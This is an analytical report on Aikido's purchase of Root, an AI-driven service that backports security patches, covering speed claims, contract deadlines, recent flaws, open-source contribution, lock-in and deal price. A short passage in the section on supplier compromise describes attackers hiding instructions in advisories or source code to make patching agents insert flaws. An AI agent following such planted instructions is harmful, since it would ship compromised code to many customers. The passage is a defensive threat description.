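Root's figures range from a minute to two months because they measure different things.

| Time | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 seconds | Supplying a fix that Root already has | Gordon, February 2026 |
| 30 to 45 minutes | Researching, making and checking a new fix | Gordon, February 2026 |
| 15 to 40 minutes | The same work | SiliconANGLE and The Next Web, at the time of the deal |
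| 7, 14 or 60 days | The deadline for a critical, high or medium-severity flaw | Root's documentation |

The agents may have become faster between February and June, or Root may have counted differently. None of these sources gives the number of patches behind the ranges or the share that took longer. A patch that a person has to inspect closely probably takes longer than 45 minutes.

Gordon compares the 30 to 45 minutes with an "industry average" of 7 to 17 days and calls the difference "up to a 340× improvement". Gordon probably divided seven days by 30 minutes, which gives 336, but doesn't define the average or give a source for it. If the average includes the time companies take to install and deploy a fix, it covers steps that Root's figure leaves out. In the bakery's timeline, replacing two weeks of manual work with Root's hour makes the whole process about four and a half times as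 fast.

### What the service commitments cover

Customers can hold Root only to the deadlines in their contracts. In its documentation for packages, Root promises a patch within 7 days "after CVE publication" for critical flaws, 14 days for high-severity flaws and 60 for medium. Root gives the same deadlines for container images and says it is often much faster.

But Root starts counting the time only when it has found a candidate fix, according to its *Vulnerability Statuses*. If text-template's maintainers took a month to write their fix, Root could deliver a patch five weeks after the CVE appeared and still be on time.

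Root's *Service Level Agreement* counts candidates from related Linux distributions, *forks* (separately maintained copies of a project), and pull requests that Root has validated but the maintainers have not accepted, as well as from upstream. This helps customers because a fix proposed by a stranger can start the deadline. Before relying on the phrase "after CVE publication", customers should read the agreement's clause on when the deadlines begin.

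The agreement sets a flaw's severity by its score in the US National Vulnerability Database, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A score of 9.0 or more is critical, and 7.0 to 8.9 is high. CVSS has several versions, which can score the same flaw differently. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) lists the autumn's Java flaw at 8.1, while Aikido's *Java4Shell Java RCE* lists it at 9.2 under version 4.0. The choice of version could therefore determine whether Root has 7 days or 14.

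The deadlines also depend on what the customer pays. Root's listing on Amazon's software marketplace offers only "reasonable-effort remediation" on the cheapest plan and contractual deadlines on the middle one. The most expensive plan promises seven days for both critical and high-severity flaws, with service credits. Root's *End the Endless CVE Backlog* gives a 30-day deadline for critical and high-severity flaws in images. It also describes library plans with a limit such as ten fixes a week. At that rate, a company with 300 outstanding fixes would wait 30 weeks for the last of them, however quickly the agents made each patch.

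Some competitors promise more and others less. Broadcom promises to fix critical and high-severity flaws in its container images within two business days of a verified upstream fix (*Understanding the Vulnerability Remediation SLA for Bitnami Secure Images*). TuxCare aims for 14 days but commits only to "commercially reasonable efforts". HeroDevs also gives 14 days (*There's a CVE and no patch available because the version is end-of-life*).

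It is unclear whether Aikido Libraries has the same deadlines as Root's own service, so customers should check their contract with Aikido. They may need patches sooner than those deadlines require. In an article about NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, Aikido describes a client who demands critical patches within 48 hours of their availability. If that client counts from the upstream release, a company that waits for Root could miss the client's deadline while Root still has five days to deliver the patch.

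### The BigID case

Aikido and Root's main example of speed is BigID, where 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 300 of them high or critical, were cleared in two weeks. SiliconANGLE attributes the figures to Root, while The Next Web repeats them as fact.

The figures may be accurate, but a supplier chooses which customer stories to tell, and this one doesn't include the number of different flaws. If all six images contained the same vulnerable copy of OpenSSL, a scanner could count it six times, and one patch would clear all six findings. The story also leaves out how many fixes were Debian or Ubuntu updates that BigID could have installed for free, and whether the two weeks include deploying the new images.

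BigID's case shows how fast Root can clear a backlog of old flaws, which is useful to a company whose scanner has found many of them. It is little evidence of how soon a customer would get a patch for a newly disclosed flaw.

### How often attackers strike first

The Next Web wrote that attackers hit "almost a third of known vulnerabilities on or before the day they surface". manda.be made nearly the same claim. Neither gave a source or explained which set of vulnerabilities the figure was based on.

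The figure of a third probably comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. It counted 884 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025 and found evidence that about 29% of them were attacked on or before the day the CVE was published. That is about 256 vulnerabilities, or roughly 0.5% of the year's approximately 48,000 new CVEs, so the figure can't be a third of all known vulnerabilities.

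The true share is probably somewhat higher because some attacks go unnoticed. But defenders may already have a fix when an attack precedes the CVE's publication, since some maintainers release a fix first and request a CVE later.

The smaller number still matters, because attackers tend to choose flaws that are worth exploiting. No patching service can stop an attack that comes before disclosure, because its provider doesn't yet know the flaw exists. A later patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so a company may also need to search its servers for signs of a break-in. Faster patching helps with the other 71% of exploited vulnerabilities, where the first known attack came after publication.

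### Brotli, PHP and Java in autumn 2026

Several serious flaws in widely used software became public in October and November 2026. They show how little time defenders can have, but they are too few and too prominent to represent vulnerabilities in general.

The last column of the table shows when a seven-day deadline would expire if it started with upstream's first fix.

| Flaw | Public | Upstream fix | Attacks | Seven days after the fix |
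|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brotli | 21 October | 21 October for Node.js, later for other software | First one reported by the end of October | 28 October |
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | 21 October, with a further fix on 19 November | Confirmed by US authorities | 28 October |
| PHP upload tracking | 23 October | Due on 19 November | Unclear | 26 November |
| Java | 17 November | 17 November | Attempts by 19 November | 24 November |

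The Brotli flaw lets specially made compressed data overwrite a program's memory, which can give an attacker control. Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on servers, released its fixes on 21 October, and other projects had released theirs by 23 October, according to *Brotli flaw CVE-2026-111497 hits Node.js, Python and Bun*. But many projects contain their own copy of the Brotli code. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found the flaw in two Python packages on 22 October, and their report, *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026), notes that each copy needs its own fix. Microsoft's .NET still had no fix on 24 October, but Kovacs reported on 26 October that Microsoft had released one (*Node2Shell*, 2026).

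Some scanners were slow to recognise the Python packages as vulnerable. The CVE record named Google's Brotli project but not the packages on PyPI, so tools that looked up package names could miss them. A patching service that starts from CVE records could have the same problem. Somebody first has to connect the flaw to the package, which adds a delay that the bakery's timeline leaves out.

Within days of the fix, the security company ELLIO found someone scanning the internet for servers that accept Brotli data (*Node2Shell (CVE-2026-111497) aka HTTP2Shell and Broccoli2Shell*, 2026). It had reported the first attack by the end of October.

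Backports would have been useful here. Google fixed three release lines of its own library, but the Python package `Brotli` was fixed only in version 1.2.1. A team that had pinned version 1.1.0 needed either that upgrade or a backport, and Google's fix for the 1.1 line would have been easy for Root to copy. Node.js 20 and older lines got no upstream fix. Root says its image service also repairs programs such as Node.js and Python themselves, so people using those older lines are the kind of customers Aikido Images is meant for.

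On 21 October, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Two days later, they disclosed another flaw, in the feature that tracks file uploads. Security NEXT's *「PHP」にあらたな脆弱性、対象環境は限定的* (2026) reports that they had no fix ready and advised users to switch the feature off. They considered the risk limited because an attack needed several unusual conditions, so they left the fix for a normal release. In *PHP schedules a critical security release for 19 November, including CVE-2026-115560*, Aikido expected the fix 27 days after disclosure. The last column of the bakery's timeline uses this delay.

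The November release also completed the repair of PHP2Shell. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of the seven flaws it fixed was an incomplete fix from October. As with Next.js's first repair, a faithful backport of the October fix would probably have copied the gap, leaving it open for 29 days. Security NEXT also reported that US authorities had confirmed attacks using PHP2Shell. Taylor (2026), in *PHP 19 November 2026 Security Releases*, found that standard Joomla and WordPress sites were not exposed to the November flaws but advised their owners to update anyway.

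Oracle released a fix for the Java flaw on 17 November, the day the flaw became public. Researchers at the security company Calif had found it with the help of AI, according to *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026). VulnCheck offered its customers a working exploit at 6 p.m. US Eastern time that day, according to *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938* (Condon, 2026). *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempted attacks, none confirmed as successful, two days after disclosure, when a supplier with a seven-day deadline would still have had five days left.

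Attempts don't always lead to break-ins. Condon says the Java flaw affects only certain recent processors. Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking it over also requires finding out where the program keeps its data in memory. CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation by 30 November. Companies that couldn't update immediately could switch off the faulty code with a setting that VulnCheck had tested on three Java versions.

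No known public record shows whether or when Aikido offered a backport for any of these flaws. Aikido told Brotli users to upgrade and Java users to install Oracle's new builds, though a patched copy could have been available to paying customers at the same time. But a company that sells fast patching could easily publish the hour each patch became available, and these flaws would have been a good opportunity to do so.

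### Why OSV dates say little about speed

The time between the date of a CVE and the publication date of Root's public OSV record for it is not a reliable measure of how quickly Root patches flaws. Root (2026) published its record for CVE-2018-16469, a flaw in the npm package merge, on 18 June 2026. That was more than seven years after the date of the CVE, but Root did not exist when researchers found the flaw.

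The date shows when Root published the record, which may be long after it made the patch. Root's agents also start automatically only when a customer subscribes to the package, so a long gap could mean that nobody had asked for the patch.

Root (2026) also gives a single date, 1 April 2026, for every patched release in its record for CVE-2026-2229, a flaw in the web-request package undici. The record lists several patched releases for each of several old versions. Root may have made some of them weeks apart, so a customer on one version may have waited much longer than a customer on another.

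The date of the merge record is also in doubt. The record lists a version named 1.2.1-aikido.2, but its last recorded change was on 18 June, 12 days before Aikido announced the acquisition. Either the companies, which were already partners, prepared the new names in advance, or somebody changed the record without updating its date.

Even with accurate dates, an average patch time based on the records would include only successes, because a flaw that Root tried and failed to patch has no record of a fix.

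Customers can get better evidence from their own accounts. Root shows them when it fixed each CVE in a package, and its provenance records include the time of delivery. For the last 20 critical flaws in its software, including those Root has not fixed, a customer could record when upstream released each fix, when Root delivered its patch and when the patched code reached the customer's servers. The customer could then measure Root's speed separately from its own.

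## Returning fixes to open source and depending on a patch supplier

Root's customers pay for its patches, but Aikido promised with the acquisition to give some away. According to SiliconANGLE, Aikido will backport fixes for "critical, actively exploited open-source vulnerabilities" in the ecosystems it supports and contribute the backports upstream.

As worded, the promise covers only flaws that are both rated critical and under attack. manda.be's version leaves out the word "critical", so the promise may be somewhat wider. Either way, it covers few flaws. The number of flaws VulnCheck counted as newly exploited in 2025 was less than 2% of the number of new CVEs that year, and many of those exploited flaws were in commercial products.

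Fixes for all other flaws, such as the medium-severity Bootstrap flaw listed in OSV, remain a paid product. Even when Aikido gives a patch away, it can charge for the finished package, the scanner records and the delivery deadline.

Press reports of the promise don't explain who decides that a flaw is "actively exploited", or whether paying customers get the fix first. It is also unclear what Aikido has contributed since July 2026. No accepted or refused backport seems to have drawn public attention, but that is weak evidence that Aikido has offered none, because contributions appear in each project's code repository, sometimes under an engineer's personal name. Aikido could show what it has contributed by publishing a list with a link to each patch.

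### Nowhere to merge a backport

Suppose Aikido offers text-template's maintainers a backport for version 1.4.0. They can't merge it into their main branch, which already contains the fix. They need a branch for the 1.x line, which they may have closed years ago. Somebody would have to reopen it, get the old build tools working, review the patch and publish version 1.4.1. They would also have to label the release so that new users don't get it instead of 3.0.0. Users of the old line might then expect a backport for the next flaw too.

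If the maintainers did all this, the bakery would benefit more than it does from a private patch. Invoice-maker probably accepts any compatible 1.x release, so the developer could install 1.4.1 from npm with an ordinary update, without a token or an override. The public vulnerability record could list 1.4.1 as fixed, and scanners would stop reporting that version as vulnerable.

Whether maintainers accept a fix also depends on when it is offered. Version 3 of Helm, a tool for installing applications on server clusters, will get no security patches after February 2027, according to *this week in package management* (2026). If the maintainers were offered a backport in January 2027, they could release it to every user, but by March they would probably reject it.

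Root's sales argument rests on this problem. In Root's e-book on backporting, Amaral writes that "Maintainers generally don't patch old versions". Customers need Root for the versions that upstream maintainers are least likely to accept patches for.

The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026 show why it can be difficult to return a backport to the original project. Jadin (2026) notes in *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* that PHP fixed only versions 8.2 and later. A backport for 8.1 would have helped many sites, but PHP no longer maintained a branch that could include it. Jadin's employer, the web host Reclaim Hosting, moved its managed sites on 8.1 or older to 8.2, and had patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day of the release.

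Contributing a fix upstream makes most sense when a project still supports an older release line but hasn't released the fix for it, because the maintainers already have a branch for the patch and a reason to publish it. Bressers discussed these backport gaps with Nisimi. For abandoned release lines, Aikido could put the patch in a public copy of the project, where anyone could use it without the maintainers' help. The fix would stay open source, but users would have to find Aikido's copy and trust it.

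### The load on maintainers

Adrian Estrada welcomed Aikido's promise. Estrada is chief technology officer of NodeSource, which sells tools and support for Node.js, and a director of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js and other JavaScript projects. Estrada told The Next Web that maintainers are "drowning in security work" and that the backports reduce their workload. This is an informed opinion about what maintainers need, but Estrada gave it as part of the publicity for the deal, before Aikido had any results to show.

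A patch from outside saves a maintainer the time needed to write it but adds time for review, so whether it helps depends on which is scarcer. PHP's experience suggests it is often review time. According to David (2026) in *Check Your PHP Version*, a developer found the first signs of one of the PHP2Shell flaws in 2024, but the fix stalled for months. AI-assisted research showed how serious the flaw was only in August 2026. PHP has one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu*. More patches from outside would also have had to wait for review.

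AI has made that queue longer. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 after receiving a large number of poor ones, many written with AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. AI tools also found dozens of genuine bugs in curl that year, so Stenberg could not ignore everything AI produced. A maintainer who receives an AI-written backport has the same trouble telling good work from bad.

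Root's research notes and test results could make its patches easier to judge than most, but they would not guarantee acceptance. Maintainers "don't accept changes simply because they work", according to VMware's open-source blog, and expect contributors to explain how a change solves the problem. Someone at Aikido would have to answer questions and revise the patch, which takes staff time that no customer pays for directly.

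Several suppliers may also send patches for the same flaw. On 25 June, five days before the Root deal, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a shared effort to fix and disclose flaws in critical open-source software. It has a common incident response team and a single disclosure process, which could spare maintainers from dealing with each company separately. The launch members included Chainguard, Red Hat, Google and Microsoft, but not Aikido or Root.

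### What licences and EU law require

Open-source licences do not oblige Root to send its patches upstream. Most npm packages have permissive licences such as MIT, which let a company sell a modified copy as long as it keeps the copyright notice. *Copyleft* licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified program to make the source code available to the recipients under the same licence. Root would have to make that code available to its customers, not to the maintainers, although any customer could pass it on.

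Root (2025) promises in its licence policy to provide source code on request for packages under version 2 of the GPL and automatically for those under version 3. It keeps the code in a public repository for at least three years. But the policy describes only container images and doesn't mention the AGPL, which also requires source code to be offered to people who use a modified program over a network. A customer whose website relies on a patched AGPL package should ask Root how visitors can get the source.

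The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It applies to companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to the component's maintainer and share the code for any fix it has developed. These duties apply from 11 December 2027 and are not limited to critical or exploited flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

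The Act does not cover the bakery because it only runs its order form on its own website. If it sold the program to other bakeries, it would become a manufacturer. It is less clear who would have to share a fix that the bakery had bought from Root, since the bakery did not develop it. If Root's patched packages count as products, Aikido might have to share every backport with the upstream maintainers from December 2027. That is far more than it has promised to share, though the maintainers could still ignore the backports.

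A customer who wants to share a fix should check the contract first. Root's *Terms of Service* (2025) let customers use its diff files for "internal compliance, audit, and security purposes", which may not cover sending them to a maintainer. Under the same terms, patched packages keep their original open-source licences, so sharing the patched code itself is probably safer.

### Building through a private registry

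The bakery downloads all its npm packages through Root's registry, so a fresh installation fails when the registry is down, even if the developer only wants to correct a price. An invalid token has a similar effect, producing the "401 Unauthorized" error listed in Root's npm guide. The shop stays online because its server already has the packages.

Root's service agreement sets a target of 99.9% availability. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, not counting planned maintenance or failures at Root's cloud providers.

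Larger customers can reduce this risk by running their own registry, which keeps copies of what it downloads. Root lets customers mirror its registries this way. Aikido's *Registry Proxy* works with two common private registries, Artifactory and Nexus, and currently supports npm and PyPI packages. It blocks malware, rejects very new packages and supplies patched versions where they exist. With the proxy, customers don't have to edit each project, but Aikido's service determines which file a developer receives.

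### Patches piling up on an old version

Each new flaw found in a pinned version adds another patch to it. Root (2026) lists five patched releases of aiohttp 3.9.1, a Python package for web requests, that fix one high-severity flaw. They are numbered 2 to 6, so an earlier release presumably fixed something else. Only Root's customers run 3.9.1+root.io.6, so if two patches interact badly, fewer people are likely to notice than if the bug were in an upstream release. The eventual upgrade also gets larger and riskier as the upstream project releases new versions.

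Root's deadlines may also weaken when serious flaws in an old version surge, which is when they matter most. Under its service agreement, the deadlines become "advisory targets" if new critical and high-severity flaws in a version arrive at more than 2.5 times the project's monthly average over the past year. A package with four such flaws a year averages 0.33 a month, which puts the threshold at 0.83, so a single new flaw in one month exceeds it. Read literally, the clause could make the deadlines advisory for any package with four or fewer serious flaws a year, which includes most packages.

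Root may not apply the clause this way, and the agreement doesn't define the period for measuring the new rate. A customer should ask for the contract to specify a minimum number of flaws. Support for versions that upstream has abandoned, or that have many CVEs, may also cost extra.

### If attackers compromise the supplier

On Amazon's marketplace, Root describes itself as "the security boundary between upstream open source and your build environment". An attacker who took over its build system or registry could reach many customers at once.

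Security companies are vulnerable to this too. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to attack four projects in under ten days, according to Aikido (2026). Two of them, Trivy and Checkmarx KICS, are security scanners. Root's agents could also be attacked through the advisories and source code they read, which strangers have written. An attacker could hide instructions in that material to try to make an agent add a flaw to a patch, which the tests and human review would then have to catch.

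Python customers with an unchanged pin are particularly exposed because their next build could automatically install a tampered release. Those who also pin Root's suffix and record the checksum can read the diff before accepting a new release. Teams that use Aikido's daily pull requests can do the same, unless they merge them automatically.

Using Root can also reduce risk, because the customer installs fewer brand-new upstream releases. But under Root's contract, the customer bears most of the cost of a failure. Except in cases such as gross negligence, Root's liability is limited to the fees for the previous 12 months. If the bakery paid $5,000 a year and a faulty patch led to a break-in that cost $200,000, the bakery could recover at most $5,000 from Root.

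### When the subscription ends

Root says in its documentation that customers face "no vendor lock-in, and no switching cost". This is largely true of the application's own code, which still imports packages under their usual names. It also holds for the operating system, since a team on Debian can stay on Debian, but it does not hold for the patches.

The table follows Root's terms of December 2025. Aikido may use different ones for Aikido Libraries.

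| What the customer has | After the subscription ends |
|---|---|
| The running application | Keeps working |
| Patched packages already downloaded | Still work, but the terms are unclear on the right to use them |
| Access to Root's registry | Ends |
| Diff files, SBOMs and VEX statements | Customer may keep using them internally |
| Patches for new flaws | None |
| Help with the move | 30 days of "reasonable transition assistance" |

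The terms are unclear on the second row. They license customers to use the patched packages "during the subscription term", but also say that the packages keep their open-source licences, which normally don't expire. A customer should get written confirmation that it can keep running the copies it has after the subscription ends.

Patched flaws can also return without warning. If a Python developer removes Root's registry from the settings and leaves the pin `requests==2.31.0` unchanged, pip installs the original package from PyPI, without Root's patches. In npm, the override still names Root's copy, so the build is more likely to fail and alert the developer.

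The main difficulty in leaving Root is doing the upgrades that the customer has put off. In the earlier example with a 36% chance of breakage, each upgrade took an average of 4.6 hours. At that rate, if the bakery had 12 patched packages, upgrading them all would take about 55 hours. The developer would have to do that work within weeks or find another supplier of patches for the same old versions.

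Customers can't leave quickly over a late patch either. They must wait until Root has taken twice as long as its deadline for a critical flaw allows, let its specialists work on the problem for 30 days, and then give Root another 45 days to fix it. With a seven-day deadline, that could take 89 days. If a customer leaves and later returns, Root's deadlines for packages won't cover flaws discovered during the gap, because they apply only to those discovered after a subscription starts.

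### Patches that customers build themselves

Root also sells Patch Stream, which delivers the patch instead of a finished package. Root supplies the changes as source code or a binary patch, with its research, its test results and instructions for merging the changes. The customer reviews the changes and builds the package on its own systems. Root intends Patch Stream for organisations such as large institutions whose critical systems may not be modified by outsiders or whose networks are cut off from the internet.

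With Patch Stream, a customer can build without Root's registry, and an attacker who took over that registry could not replace the customer's packages. The customer also keeps everything needed to rebuild the patched version. However, the customer still relies on Root for the next patch, and a binary patch is much harder to review than source code.

Only enterprise customers can buy Patch Stream, so it is little use to the bakery. But Root includes a diff with every fix. The developer could store the diff for text-template with the application's code and use a free tool such as patch-package to apply it to the original package from npm. That gives a small team much of the same independence for a few important packages, though the team has to maintain the process.

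### Preparing to leave

A careful customer prepares for the end of the subscription while it still has access:

1. **Keep copies.** The bakery should store each patched package, its checksum, the diff and the original source somewhere that Root doesn't control. A registry cache is not enough if it deletes files that nobody has requested recently.
2. **Record each patch.** For text-template, the entry would give Root's version number, the CVE, upstream's fixed version (3.0.0) and the reason for not upgrading, which is the renamed function. If invoice-maker's maintainers update their code, the reason disappears, and so should the patch.
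3. **Set a date for the real upgrade.** It should come before the subscription renews. Root's subscriptions renew automatically unless the customer gives at least 30 days' notice, so a team that starts looking at upgrades in the last month is too late.
4. **Rehearse leaving.** Once a year, the developer can take a test copy of the application, remove Root's token and registry settings, clear the package caches and try to build it from the stored copies. A second build with the original packages, scanned without Root's VEX files, would list the known flaws that come back without Root.

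## What Aikido paid and what it gained

Aikido has not said what it paid for Root. The only public figure is Calcalist's estimate of $70 million to $100 million, which The Next Web and others repeated. Calcalist doesn't give a source for the estimate or say whether it includes payments that depend on Root's later performance.

The estimate can still be set against other known amounts:

| Compared with | Amount | Estimated price in proportion |
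|---|---|---|
| Money Root had raised | $37.6 million | 1.9 to 2.7 times |
| Root's employees | About 25 | $2.8 million to $4 million each |
| Aikido's valuation in January 2026 | $1 billion | 7% to 10% |
| All the money Aikido had raised | About $85 million | 82% to 118% |

Calcalist gives a lower total of about $31 million, which seems to cover only Root's 2022 round. Using that total would raise the first ratio to between 2.3 and 3.2. Insight Partners and StepStone Group co-led the 2022 round, according to SiliconANGLE.

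The last row suggests that Aikido did not pay entirely in cash. Even the lowest estimate for Root is more than the $60 million Aikido raised in January. SecurityWeek's *Aikido Security Raises $60 Million at $1 Billion Valuation* puts Aikido's total funding at a little over $84 million, and Aikido had been spending that money since 2022. Aikido probably paid part of the price in its own shares, although revenue or a loan could have covered some of it.

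### What Root's investors may have earned

At a price of about twice the money Root had raised, its investors may not have doubled their money, because founders and employees also own part of a startup. If Aikido paid $85 million and investors owned 60% of Root, they would receive $51 million, or 1.4 times what they put in. They invested most of their money in 2022, so they would have earned about 8% a year. If they owned 40%, their share would be $34 million, less than the $37.6 million they invested. Investors' contracts often entitle them to their money back before anyone else is paid, so they might instead recover the $37.6 million.

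Root's 2022 investors may have valued the company above its sale price. If they received less than 31% of it for their $31 million, they valued it at more than $100 million. Investors in such rounds commonly take about 20%, which would have valued Root at $155 million.

Payment in shares could change the result again. If Aikido paid half of the $85 million in its own shares at January's valuation, those shares were worth roughly three and a half times as much after its December funding round. Sellers who kept them would then have cash and shares worth about $190 million in total.

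Whether Aikido got a good price depends largely on Root's revenue, which neither company has published. If Root's annual revenue was $5 million, Aikido paid 17 times that amount with its $85 million purchase. If it was $20 million, Aikido paid about four times. Customer stories don't settle this. Root says that SixWorks, which IBM owns, avoided more than $300,000 in projected costs of moving its containers to a different base. That suggests a large customer might pay well for Root's service. But the figure is the seller's estimate of a saving, and it doesn't show what SixWorks paid.

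The price per Root employee is even less informative because Aikido also bought a product, a stock of finished patches and a customer list. At its December valuation, Aikido was worth about $10 million per employee.

### What Aikido could already do

Before Root was involved, Aikido's scanner found vulnerable packages and images, and its AutoFix feature proposed upgrades. AutoFix was less useful when an upgrade might break something. Root's images, which Aikido released on 9 July 2025, covered those cases (Aikido, *Hardened container images, Autogenerated OpenAPI specs, and dependency scanning in IDE*, 2025). Aikido found the flaws and proposed switching to Root's images, and Root did the patching.

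Aikido also offered patched packages before it bought Root. It lists "Hardened Libraries" among its releases for the third quarter of 2025. The list doesn't name a supplier, but it was probably TuxCare, whose packages AutoFix also offers. In February 2026, Aikido added its own analysis of which upgrades would break a customer's code.

By the time of the deal, Aikido could find a flaw, judge whether an upgrade was risky and deliver another company's patch, but it apparently could not itself produce backports at scale.

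### Why buy a supplier

In reports on the deal, Delbare says Aikido bought Root because Root fixes the software versions teams actually run and produces hundreds of patches a day. Riopel told manda.be that Root exists to "skip the debate and just fix the problem". These reasons explain why Aikido would want Root's patches, but it could already sell them as a partner.

One reported gain, Root's staff, did require a purchase or at least a lot of hiring. They give Aikido the start of its planned development centre in Israel. Engineers with years of experience in automated patching are hard to find, though neither company has given that as the reason for the deal.

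Delbare also said the deal would solve the problem "for everyone, not just the 1%", which suggests Aikido may have had a commercial reason for it. Aikido presumably had to pay Root for its images when the two companies were partners. Now that it owns Root, it can give a finished patch to another customer at almost no extra cost, so it can afford to include patches in cheaper plans.

Three other likely reasons are also inferences:

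- **Securing the supply.** A competitor could have bought Root and stopped supplying Aikido.
- **Choosing what to patch.** Aikido's scanner already lists the packages its customers use, so Root could patch the most common ones before anyone subscribes to them.
- **Selling one product.** The Next Web calls a patching engine "a natural next piece" for a company that sells a single platform. A customer who gets the scan and the patch from the same company has one contract and one place to ask for help.

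Buying Root also has drawbacks. Aikido can no longer switch suppliers cheaply if Root's patches disappoint. Root may also find it harder to sell through other security companies. In July 2025, it advertised its patches to "the Entire Security Ecosystem", and its list of compatible scanners includes products that compete with Aikido's. The makers of those products now have less reason to promote Root.

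The purchases of Trag, Allseek and Haicker in 2025 fit the same strategy of adding AI tools to one platform. *Aikido Security Pricing in 2026* (Pathak, 2026) lists code-quality checks in Aikido's cheapest paid plan and penetration tests from $4,000 each. Trag probably contributed to the code-quality checks, and Allseek and Haicker to the penetration tests. Reports on the Root deal don't include prices for the three earlier purchases, so those purchases don't help in judging what Aikido paid for Root. Aikido had sold Root's images for almost a year before the acquisition, so it had a chance to see whether customers used them and how often they complained.

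### Where the patches appear in Aikido's prices

Aikido has moved patched software into cheaper plans. On an older price list from Aikido, hardened images and a feature called "Extended Life for Popular Libraries" came only with the Advanced plan. GetApp's *Aikido Security* (2026), a software directory's listing from November, shows a different arrangement:

| Feature | Plan on the older list | Plan in November 2026 |
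|---|---|---|
| Patched packages | Advanced | Basic, $350 a month |
| Patched container images | Advanced | Pro, $700 a month |
| Images that meet FIPS, a US government standard for encryption | Not listed | Advanced, $1,050 a month |

The two products in the first row may differ. "Extended Life for Popular Libraries" sounds like it covers a limited set of well-known packages, and it probably used TuxCare's patches, whereas Aikido Libraries uses Root's.

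There is little sign that Aikido raised its prices to pay for the change. The older price list puts the Basic plan at 300 a month but doesn't name a currency. Pathak, who writes for Aikido's competitor CodeAnt AI, found in July that European visitors saw €300 and Americans saw $350, so the older figure may be in euros.

The November listing includes patched packages from the Basic plan upwards and patched images only from Pro. Customers on the free plan would therefore get neither, although manda.be states that both products are available to all Aikido customers. The private registry proxy comes only with Advanced.

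The Basic plan would cost the bakery $3,780 a year with annual billing. It covers ten users, but the bakery has only one developer. If the developer's time costs $100 an hour, the subscription equals about 38 hours of work. In the earlier example with a 36% chance of breakage, installing a backport instead of upgrading saved 2.6 hours on average. The bakery would need about 15 such backports a year for the saved time to cover the subscription. A team that already pays for Aikido's scanner gets the patched packages at no extra charge.

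It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much revenue the patches bring in, because Aikido sells them in a bundle. A customer on the Basic plan may have bought it for the patches, the code review or the compliance reports.

### The $370 million round

On 3 December 2026, five months after the Root deal, Aikido announced that it had raised $370 million at a valuation of $4 billion. PSG Equity, which had invested in January, led the round. *Belgium’s Aikido Security raises $370M at $4B valuation for AI cyber defence* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the growth fund of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the new investors. Evertiq's *Aikido raises $370M to advance autonomous cybersecurity defense* (2026) describes the round as "pre-emptive", which usually means that investors offered the money before the company sought it. Riley reports that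 the round brought Aikido's total funding to more than $450 million.

Aikido says its revenue has grown fivefold since January. It plans to expand in cloud and device security, including cloud systems that repair their own flaws, and to grow from 400 employees to more than 700 in 2027.

Aikido has made no known statement crediting Root with any of this growth. Evertiq's summary of the press release doesn't mention Root. The only product launched since January that it names is Noon, which protects employees from AI-written phishing and deepfakes. Delbare's remark that fixing is now the bottleneck applies to Root's work, but also to AutoFix and the agents that repair customers' own code.

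The timing doesn't show that Root caused the growth either. Aikido's revenue grew fivefold in the year before its January round, according to Tech.eu's *$60M Series B propels Aikido into the global unicorn ranks* (2026). Aikido was therefore growing about as fast before it owned Root as it did in 2026, and it didn't own Root for nearly half of that year.

The number of teams using Aikido is no better evidence. Aikido reported more than 100,000 teams in January and again at the time of the Root deal in June, then more than 200,000 in December. It may not have updated the figure between January and June, so much of the increase could have come before the deal.

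Outside events may also have helped. Stanciuc reports that after the PHP2Shell flaws became public in October, attempts to exploit them eventually reached the millions and the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered immediate patching. Attacks on that scale give companies a reason to buy many kinds of security software. Measuring Root's contribution would require Aikido to publish how many customers use the patched packages and images, and how many joined or moved to a more expensive plan to get them.

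### Chainguard's valuation

Chainguard, another supplier of patched open-source software, raised $356 million in April 2025 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Fortune's *Chainguard secures $356 million Series D as valuation soars to $3.5 billion* (2025). That valuation is 35 to 50 times the estimated price of Root, and the round brought in more than nine times as much as Root had raised in total.

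Chainguard was a larger business. Kleiner Perkins' *Chainguard* (2025), a statement by the firm that led the round, puts its catalogue at more than 1,400 container images. Chainguard had announced its patched libraries only a month earlier, so its valuation rested mostly on its images and on what investors expected from its other products.

The two figures also measure different things. In a funding round, investors buy a small part of a company, often with special rights such as getting their money back first. The valuation applies the price of those shares to the whole company. In an acquisition, the buyer pays for the whole company. Chainguard's valuation shows that investors expected a large market for patched open-source software, but judging whether Aikido bought Root cheaply would also require revenue figures for both companies.
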